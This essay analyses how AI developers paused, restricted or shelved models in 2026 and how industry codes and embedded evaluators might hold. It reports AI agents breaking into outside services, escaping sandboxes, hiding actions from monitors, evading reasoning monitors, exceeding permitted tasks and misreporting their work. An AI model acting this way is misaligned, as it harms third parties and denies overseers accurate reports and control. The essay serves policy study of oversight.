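Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave it only to about 50 organisations, mostly companies and groups that maintain important software. It restricted access because the model was so good at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws, and it wanted these organisations to repair the flaws first. It offered them up to $100 million of free use. Anthropic said that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction.

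By restricting Mythos, Anthropic gave up whatever everyone else would have paid for it. That loss was probably smaller than it seems, because Anthropic was short of computing power and could use the same chips to sell other models. If people had used Mythos to attack customers, Anthropic would have faced lawsuits and a damaged reputation. News that a model was too dangerous to release is also good advertising for the company that built it. These motives are enough to explain the restriction, but Anthropic may also have been worried about the attacks themselves.

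Anthropic has since sold other strong models more widely. In November 2026, its Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest on a general index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026).

### Pauses after things had gone wrong

OpenAI's longest pause came after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It first stopped running its frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then suspended reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

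Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) presented the pause as a response to the incident, in which the models also hacked four other, unnamed services. OpenAI's second reason, given in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), was early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking.

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it had specified good enough safeguards. In August it kept many Astra training runs and tests paused but let some continue in environments that met its new security requirements. This honoured the promise only if the new requirements met the Critical standard, and it was up to OpenAI to decide whether they did.

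The company wrote that the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays". It gave a figure only for automated monitoring, which uses roughly 20 percent as much computing as the activity it checks. At that rate, a developer that spends $100 million running monitored models would spend about $20 million more on the monitoring. Unlike a pause, which ends after some weeks, monitoring adds to expenses for as long as it is in use.

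OpenAI paused training for the second time on 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found ways onto the internet through previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services, which OpenAI then repaired.

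In October the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses from an earlier review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked this.

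The two training pauses lasted about 25 days together. If they delayed all of OpenAI's future profits by that long, they cost the company, which was worth $1.4 trillion, almost $10 billion at an interest rate of 10 percent a year. The true cost was probably much lower, because other research continued and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra between the pauses. But even at $10 billion, pausing could have been a sound commercial decision. If the pauses cut the chance of another serious incident by 20 percentage points, they paid for themselves as long as that incident would have cost OpenAI at least $50 billion, which is about 3.6 percent of its value. For the pauses to cut the chance by that much, it must have been at least 20 percent beforehand, which is plausible because OpenAI's models had already got out once.

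Anthropic acted similarly after its own incidents. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. A month later it said it had halted outside evaluations of hacking ability. It said it had also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks, which costs less than stopping all training.

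Meta's case is the least informative. In September Mark Zuckerberg mentioned that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, but suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down. Meta makes most of its money from advertising, so a late model costs it much less than it would cost OpenAI or Anthropic. The delay also helped Zuckerberg's argument by giving him an example of a company being careful without an industry-wide rule.

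### The model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. The model sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" and that safety always involves "a trade-off".

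GPT-6.1 Astra had not harmed anyone outside the company, so in one sense this was caution before an incident. But OpenAI announced the decision eight days after a different model got onto the internet, and after months of public scrutiny. The timing was awkward for sales because OpenAI's developer conference was the next day (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

The defects also mattered to customers. A business that lets an agent work on its accounts doesn't want it to change files it wasn't asked to touch and then give a false report. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to hold the model back, even if it cared nothing about anyone else. If a company shelved a model because it might help a terrorist, even though customers would have loved it, that would be better evidence that the company cared about safety.

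OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. That was seven weeks after the announcement and between 17 and 47 days later than the planned launch, depending on the intended day in October. Before the replacement arrived, Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken the older GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had beaten it on Artificial Analysis's general index, and launched at a lower price, Mynavi News reports. Scores on the index after OpenAI's release were:

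| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 |

GPT-6 Astra scored level with Sol, OpenAI's cheaper model, so OpenAI's best product had fallen three points behind Google's and eight behind Anthropic's. OpenAI also cut Astra's main prices by 20 percent. Competition may have forced the cut, but the new model also needs less computing. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how GPT-6.1 Astra would have scored, so these figures show that waiting hurt OpenAI but not by how much.

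It is unclear whether OpenAI applied the same standard in November. According to the safety report released with the new models, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, they did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether they behave as intended, but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception". This behaviour looks uncomfortably close to one of the two faults that had kept GPT-6.1 off the market. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

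OpenAI may have fixed the serious problems and judged the remaining ones small. It may also have accepted problems in November that it had refused to accept in September, because two rivals had overtaken it. Scores for GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the same tests would help settle this.

### Conviction or calculation

The pauses after incidents are weak evidence that the companies believed in their safety principles, because a company that cared only about profit would probably have paused too. After an incident, another one looks more likely, regulators and lawyers get involved, and a second failure would be much harder to excuse.

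Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to act from conviction or purely for profit. If a company with convictions would pause after an incident 95 percent of the time and a profit-seeking one 80 percent, a pause raises the observer's estimate that the company has convictions only from 50 to 54 percent. For a refusal like Anthropic's in February, the chances might be 70 and 20 percent, which would raise the estimate to 78 percent. The inputs are guesses, but the difference between the results doesn't depend much on the exact numbers.

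Decisions that favour speed are just as ambiguous. Anthropic would have had reason to drop its promise to pause whether it sincerely believed that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier or wanted to protect its revenue. Anyone who thinks the February policy proves bad faith, or that the Pentagon dispute proves good faith, has to explain why the company dropped the promise that could have stopped training in the same week that it risked billions of dollars in the dispute.

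The public record probably also makes developers look more careful than they are. Companies announce their pauses, while the news about OpenAI's shorter tests came from people who spoke to a newspaper. A developer that skips a test has no reason to mention it, and if nothing goes wrong, outsiders may never find out.

None of the delays with known dates lasted more than about two months, so they tell us little about what a developer would do if a danger took a year to fix and a rival was about to release. The lawsuits against OpenAI may provide better evidence of motive. If claimants obtain internal documents, they could learn how much executives expected a delay to cost when they made the decision, and whether anyone proposed a longer one.

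## What a code of conduct needs in order to hold

A code of conduct is meant to make rivals take the same precautions, so that none loses customers by being careful. In the invented two-company example, a company that waits alone loses $870 million, but if the code gets both to wait, each gains $30 million.

Each company could still gain more by signing the code and then releasing early. AI developers have had little time to find out which codes companies will follow despite that temptation. Chemical manufacturers and nuclear operators have decades of experience with codes of conduct, and the two industries have had very different results.

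### Why companies want a code

Companies in the same industry share part of their reputation. If outsiders can't tell a careful company from a careless one, they will think worse of both after an accident. Anthropic warned investors that accidents at other developers could lead to "broad reputational damage to the AI industry" and "sweeping regulatory responses", Boston 25 News reported.

The whole chemical industry's reputation suffered after gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990. Except for those who lived near a plant, people did not distinguish between chemical companies.

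Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, estimated what this shared reputation cost. They measured the abnormal returns of other companies with chemical operations over the five days after each of 92 chemical accidents that killed or injured someone between 1980 and 2000. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3 percent of their value. Between Bhopal and the start of the industry's code in late 1989, it cost them about 1.1 percent, and after that the loss was negligible. An AI developer worth $1 trillion would lose $11 billion if another company's accident reduced its value by 1.1 percent.

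The timing suggests that the code helped, though something else may have changed in the same years. Barnett and King tested one alternative explanation, that the public had begun to forget Bhopal, and found no good evidence for it.

A code can also persuade legislators that they don't need to pass a law. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that citizens and officials distrust or consider unsafe. But a company worried about legislation, or its trade association, can try to change public opinion instead of the company's conduct. King and Lenox contrast this with fishing, where a fleet that overfishes runs out of fish whatever the public thinks.

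### Free-riders and empty promises

A free-rider is a company that benefits from a common rule without bearing its cost. Barnett and King found that companies in the chemical industry had plenty of opportunity to free-ride. After the industry's code began, accidents at member companies did less damage to other companies' share prices, but non-members gained as much from this as members did.

The cost of a code's failure is also often shared by the whole industry rather than borne only by individual companies, as Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*. For example, one of ten equal companies might save $100 million by ignoring a code. If that adds $200 million to the industry's expected cost from stricter laws, the company bears only $20 million of it.

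Large companies may support a code anyway. King and Lenox thought a company such as Du Pont had so much to lose from the industry's bad reputation that it would gain from improving that reputation even if others contributed nothing. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* supports this with ten years of data suggesting that chemical companies took part to keep a generally useful programme going rather than to get benefits reserved for members. Frontier developers are few and large, so some may reason the same way.

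A developer can join a code of conduct without complying with it. If the code requires "appropriate testing", the developer can call two days of testing appropriate. If nobody inspects its work, it can skip the tests and say that it ran them, and if a breach carries no penalty, it can skip them openly. Companies with poor records have more reason than most to join a code with these weaknesses, because membership makes them look like the other members.

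A company that never joins the code can do more damage in AI than one did in chemicals. A chemical company outside the code harms the industry's name if it pollutes, but it doesn't win customers just because the members are careful. An AI developer that ignores an agreed delay wins customers while the members wait.

Some scholars still expect codes to work without formal penalties. King and Lenox describe three ways this could happen: executives may be embarrassed in front of their peers, staff may adopt new values, and companies may learn better methods from one another. The chemical industry's code relied on all three.

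### Responsible Care: a code without penalties

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, started Responsible Care in October 1989 and required every member to adopt it. The programme had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but it set no targets for results. Members had to achieve an "ongoing reduction" of waste, but the programme didn't specify how much. King and Lenox note that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices.

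Each member assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. A board member of the association described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

King and Lenox used the pollution reports that factories must send to the federal government. Their data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and type of production, and treated a plant that emitted more than predicted as a poor performer.

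Companies with poor records were more likely to be members. Relative to others in their line of business, members also improved more slowly than non-members, although the difference was not statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. After 1990, the yearly rate of improvement in total emissions rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members and by less than 2 for members. Members may have reported their pollution more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

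The companies that chose to join may also have differed from the others in ways that affected their pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias by predicting membership from conditions at a company's other plants. An earlier version of the study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure to clean up a New Jersey plant gives Dow more reason to join the programme, but doesn't directly reduce pollution at its Louisiana plant. If the Louisiana plant's pollution still differs from that of similar plants, membership is a plausible cause.

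The study covered 3,278 plants belonging to 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent on average. Plants were cutting pollution by 4 percent a year, so the increase cancelled three to four years of progress. The method assumes that cleaner technology at one plant doesn't make it much cheaper to clean up another plant of the same company, which may not always be true. The earlier version, with fewer plants, found a rise of 7 to 9 percent in some calculations and no clear effect in others. Neither version found that the code reduced pollution on average.

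The code seems to have worked much better against accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), the same two economists estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69.3 percent. A different statistical method gave a reduction of only 0.66, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

A likely reason for the contrast is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Members that learned how to prevent explosions had a selfish reason to do so. A voluntary AI code would probably also do more to prevent accidents that hurt developers and their customers than to protect strangers.

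Barnett and King think Responsible Care calmed the public through plant tours and quick information after accidents. If accidents became rarer, some of the public's trust was deserved. But the industry escaped some of the blame for accidents while its members polluted no less, so the code may have weakened one commercial reason to be careful. The programme has required independent certification since 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

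### INPO: inspections with consequences

After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its first chairman, quoted by Barnett and King, said the accident had made them see that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". Rees (1994) drew on the remark for the title of *Hostages of Each Other*, a history that presents the institute as a surprising success.

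INPO sends experienced people, some borrowed from other operators, to inspect each plant roughly every two years. If they find a serious weakness, they record it and its causes as an "area for improvement" and work with the plant to correct it, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*. INPO also sends reports on accidents and other events to the whole industry, so plants can learn from each other's mistakes.

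INPO grades each plant and shows the grades to the operators' chief executives but not to the public. The chief executives must attend a meeting to discuss the evaluations, and those with poorly performing plants have to answer for the results, Claims Journal (2010) reported. The heads of similar companies are among the few people who can make a chief executive uncomfortable. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was happening at his company's nuclear plant but knew less about two of its coal-fired units.

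Poor grades also cost operators money, because their mutual insurer considers INPO's evaluations when it sets premiums. Jack Devanney, a strongly pro-nuclear blogger with little respect for the industry's federal regulator, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. The shared compensation fund also gives operators a financial reason to want strict inspections of one another's plants.

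The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs all this with its power to close a plant. Rees called the commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown the commission its assessment of a plant, and that one of these cases ended in a shutdown. INPO and the commission still work side by side, and INPO wrote part of the commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

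The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why the regulator matters. INPO criticised its management for years with little result. In 1987 the commission shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then told the owner's directors that senior managers were to blame, and the company's chairman and president left early the next year.

The evidence for INPO's success is weaker than the evidence against Responsible Care, because nearly every operator joined at once, leaving no outsiders for comparison, and because the commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Inspections can also miss serious problems. Acid ate most of the way through the reactor lid at Davis-Besse in Ohio, and neither INPO nor the commission noticed before workers found the hole in 2002.

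Nuclear operators also had less reason to cheat or keep secrets than AI developers do. Most sold electricity in separate areas at regulated prices, so a company in Ohio lost nothing by showing one in Georgia how to run a plant more safely. AI developers compete for the same customers, and an inspector from a rival could learn how to copy a developer's model, so independent inspectors would suit them better.

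These inspectors should also be separate from the industry's lobbyists. After the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling urged oil executives to press one another to improve safety. It wanted a safety institute independent of the industry's lobby group, the American Petroleum Institute, but the companies set up their new safety centre inside that group.

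### What antitrust law allows

According to King and Lenox, antitrust law is one reason the chemical association had so little control over its members. American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as almost automatically illegal. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

Developers can probably share information about attacks and test methods, publish their results in a common format, and accept an independent certifier's minimum standard while each sets its own release dates. In 2014 the federal competition authorities said properly designed sharing of information about cyberattacks was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. Congress explicitly exempted this sharing from antitrust law in 2015, let the exemption lapse at the end of September 2025, and restored it temporarily that November.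 Askell and colleagues recommended joint work on research problems and more openness to oversight, neither of which requires a common release date.

A standard can be illegal if it stops companies from doing better. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases beyond what the law required. A safety code should therefore set a minimum that any member may exceed.

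An agreed slowdown is riskier because it looks like a restriction of output. Customers have to use older models for longer and may pay more for them. Developers would reply that racing is dangerous, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1978. An association of engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings, and the Court held that competitors can't justify such an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

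Customers who win an antitrust case can recover three times their loss. If a slowdown cost customers $1 billion, the developers could owe $3 billion. In the invented example, even a 1 percent chance of owing that much would cancel one company's $30 million gain from waiting together.

The wording of an agreement could matter. "Nobody releases a model until it passes this test" is easier to defend than "nobody releases a model before June", because the first rule still lets a company release its model sooner if it makes it safe sooner.

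In 2025 American authorities showed little sympathy for competitors that limit output for a public purpose. In May the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission supported a lawsuit by Texas and other states that accused large investors of pressing competing coal companies to produce less. In August the commission got truck makers to promise not to enforce an agreement with California that committed them to follow its emission rules even if the rules lost their legal force. Neither case concerned AI, but the pending lawsuit by AI users over developers' public statements about slowing down tests more directly how the law treats such limits in the AI industry.

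Developers can reach a common rule in ways that carry less antitrust risk. They may jointly ask for a law, and a law that binds them all makes a private agreement unnecessary. The Defense Production Act also gives companies a defence against antitrust claims if the government sponsors their agreement under the Act's procedures. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used these procedures in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies. The government would first have to find that an AI agreement served national defence, which under the Act includes some kinds of emergency preparation.

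### Five questions to ask about a code

1. **Are the duties precise?** An outsider should be able to tell whether a company has broken the code, so it has to name the tests, the results that block a release and the deadlines. Andrew King, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, adds that effective programmes have a way to write new rules. AI codes need one more than most, because a test can become too easy within months.

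2. **Does it cover every serious rival?** A small developer with a weak model can stay outside without much effect on an agreed delay. But in the invented example, rivals that took just a thirtieth of the profit at stake were enough to remove everyone else's gain from waiting. For dangers such as help with biological weapons, the code also has to cover companies with few customers, because a terrorist needs only one model.

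3. **Does someone outside the companies check?** The inspectors need access to unreleased models and internal records, and the company must not be able to dismiss them for a bad report. Self-assessment was one of the main weaknesses of Responsible Care.

4. **Is the penalty larger than the gain from cheating?** If inspectors catch a breach with probability *q*, the penalty *F* has to satisfy *q* × *F* > *G*, where *G* is the gain from the breach. In the invented example *G* is $870 million, so if inspectors catch half of all breaches, the penalty must exceed $1.74 billion. Lost insurance and cancelled contracts count towards it. A regulator can impose a penalty with less antitrust risk than a group of rivals can.

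5. **What happens when an outsider breaks ranks?** If members must go on waiting while an outsider takes their customers, they will probably leave. If each may decide for itself that the outsider has released them from their duties, the code will last only until one of them wants an excuse. An independent body should confirm what the outsider has done and relax only the duties that have become pointless, for a fixed time. It should not relax protections that work whatever rivals do, such as those that stop a company's own agents from escaping.

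## Judging the AI industry's codes and pledges

AI developers have signed several codes since 2023, but only the European Union's is backed by a penalty. The penalty comes from a law that also binds companies that refused to sign the code. Under the other codes, each company either judges its own compliance or chooses who judges it.

### Four codes compared

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including promises to test models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and report their limitations. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024 (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). The first version covered only models more powerful than any then available, so a company whose models stayed below that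 level had promised very little.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also founded the Frontier Model Forum that month, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum publishes technical guidance and helps its members share information about dangers, but it does not inspect or punish them.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, and four more made the same promise later. Each would define the level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. Taken literally, this is a promise to stop even if rivals continue. But each company sets its own limit, and nobody is responsible for checking that it complies. In February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its own promise to pause, no institution had the job of deciding whether the company was still keeping its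 Seoul promise.

The European Commission published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the code sets out a way to comply with the AI Act, which binds every company that offers such models in the EU. For the most capable models, signatories must assess risks before release, use outside evaluators (with some exceptions) and report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty, but it must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

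The newest code is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026. Each company promised four layers of control: technical monitoring of its models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

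The table applies the five questions from the previous section.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | EU code, 2025 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise duties? | Few | A deadline for frameworks, but companies set their own limits | Yes for procedures, less so for acceptable risk | Few |
| Who signed? | 16 companies | 20 companies, including xAI and China's Zhipu | Most leading Western developers; xAI signed only the safety chapter | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
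| Notable absences | xAI | DeepSeek | Meta, DeepSeek | Microsoft, Amazon, DeepSeek |
| Outside check on compliance? | No | No | The EU's AI Office | An auditor the company chooses |
| Penalty? | None | None | Fines under the AI Act | None |
| If an outsider breaks ranks? | No rule | No rule | The AI Act binds outsiders in the EU too | No rule |

The 2026 accord has no rule about companies that don't sign, but this matters less than it would for an agreement to delay releases. The accord doesn't forbid anyone to release a model, so a signatory that complies loses few customers to a company that stayed out. That makes the accord easy to sign, but also means it does little to reduce the pressure to release first.

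### Whether companies kept their word

To find out whether companies had kept the eight commitments of 2023, Wang and colleagues divided them into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They looked for answers in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question. They agreed on about 76 percent of the 480 items, and the whole team discussed the rest.

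The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which had signed last, scored 13 percent.

Companies did best on promises that suited their business. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government. The average score for protecting models from theft was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

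These scores measure published evidence, so a company with excellent security that published nothing about it would score zero. Most of the commitments did not require publication, and secrecy about security can be sensible. Some high scores are equally misleading. The average for marking AI-made images and sound was 92 percent, partly because companies without models that generate images or sound passed automatically.

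The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. The forum may have helped, but its members are also among the largest developers and have more staff to write safety documents. The study also doesn't estimate what the companies would have done without the commitments, so it can't show that signing changed anything.

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is easier to check. By late 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with published frameworks, out of 20 signatories. But a company can keep this promise by publishing a weak framework. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve against 65 criteria from older safety-critical industries and gave them between 8 and 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have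 scored 52 percent, so the companies could have avoided much of the shortfall by adopting each other's practices.

There is also no agreed way to settle whether a company has broken a promise. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it was meeting its commitments, and no one could rule on the dispute, though it may have done some harm to Google's reputation.

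The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, asks outside experts to grade developers on their safety practices. In December 2025 the experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers a D or D−. No company got better than a D for its plans to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Such grades could help customers and job applicants choose between developers, but the grades depend heavily on which practices the experts consider important.

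### What the accord has produced so far

The accord had few details when the companies signed it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names no common auditor or standard testing method. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, the text allows for the possibility that its measures will later become law.

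The companies accepted their first deadlines at a meeting with government officials on 3 December. By the end of 2026 each is supposed to have an internal team and an external auditor, and to announce how it will monitor its models. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards and "will aim" to have the board committees meet, according to a White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

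The deadlines are an improvement because outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor by a certain date. But if the auditor found a serious fault, the company could still release the model on schedule without breaking the accord.

### Proposals for a common slowdown

*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026 and signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing AI research, which could delay releases. The signatories, who included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They did not ask anyone to slow down immediately, which made the statement easier for senior staff to sign.

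Siegler (2026) observed in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that by August the industry seemed to be hesitating but still had no formal agreement to slow down. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a standards body to test frontier models from the whole industry. Such a body would be a stronger check than the accord's auditors if companies couldn't choose who tested them.

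Dario Amodei proposed three steps in September: independent evaluators working inside each company, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. In its prospectus, Anthropic made the second step conditional on its rivals joining.

Anthropic had not itself slowed down when Amodei made his call. In November METR reported that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR had seen scores for unreleased models and interviewed staff. Anthropic removed much of the evidence before publication, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the findings harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and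 could help others go faster.

On 30 November Anthropic did slow down slightly, postponing pretraining of its next flagship model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires most of its abilities. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks and that Amodei denied any incident had caused it. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research projects continued.

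If the postponement delayed all of Anthropic's future profits by six weeks, it would cost the company about $19 billion, assuming a valuation of $1.7 trillion and an interest rate of 10 percent a year. The real cost is probably much lower, because the other research will make up some of the time. Anthropic also had the highest-scoring model on a leading index that month, so it could wait more easily than a company that had fallen behind. Even so, the postponement is better evidence of conviction than the pauses after incidents, and it goes further than Anthropic promised in the prospectus.

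According to UA.News, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied within hours but did not announce a matching delay. They proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human intelligence. Developers would first need to agree on how to measure that gap.

Amodei now wants Congress to make the main precautions compulsory. His five principles for a law include public risk reports, tests by the government or licensed organisations, and evaluators inside every frontier developer. A regulator could forbid the release of a model that was too dangerous. Anthropic would not promise to wait alone while competitors went ahead, but a law would apply to those competitors too, at least if they operate in the United States.

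### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded evaluators have made the most progress of all the joint proposals. An ordinary outside tester gets a nearly finished model for a short time. An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can examine training records and ask staff what went wrong, including with models the public never sees.

Anthropic first chose the consultancy Accenture and will pay it directly for its work. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture can hardly meet that standard, because it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic.

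Anthropic has since given six METR researchers access close to that of its own risk assessment teams, including company laptops and office space. It compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which government inspectors work permanently inside the largest banks. Unlike a bank, which cannot send its inspectors away, Anthropic let METR in voluntarily. METR does not accept payment for assessing risks, though it acknowledges that developers give it free access to their models.

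OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It said this work supports its promises under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The largest difference from Anthropic's arrangement is in what the evaluators may look at, as a comparison with Apollo's agreement shows:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
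|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six | Six, for four months |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk teams | Models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Authorised staff, selected by OpenAI |
| Publication | Anthropic can't block reports but may remove certain kinds of information | Apollo can publish its conclusions, but OpenAI may limit the supporting evidence |

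Details of METR's access at Anthropic come from UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, and details of Apollo's access at OpenAI come mainly from Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). Anthropic may remove customer data, legally privileged information and details of how its models are built. OpenAI has promised not to withhold information just because it is unfavourable. Both evaluators may tell readers how any removals limit their conclusions, which gives them a way to embarrass a company that hides too much. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of its agreement.

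OpenAI's other agreements are also narrow. METR will start with one large training run. Transluce has six weeks to assess the quality of OpenAI's own tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers understand and correct their models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi writes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Thezvi welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall well short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

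Evaluators who rely on conversations with staff need people who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reported that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes that its staff are afraid to speak. Whoever is right, employees who have seen colleagues dismissed will probably be more cautious with outside evaluators.

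Even complete access wouldn't make the results certain. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to tell from a test how a model will behave in other settings. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), evaluations become less accurate as systems become more complex, for instance when several agents work together.

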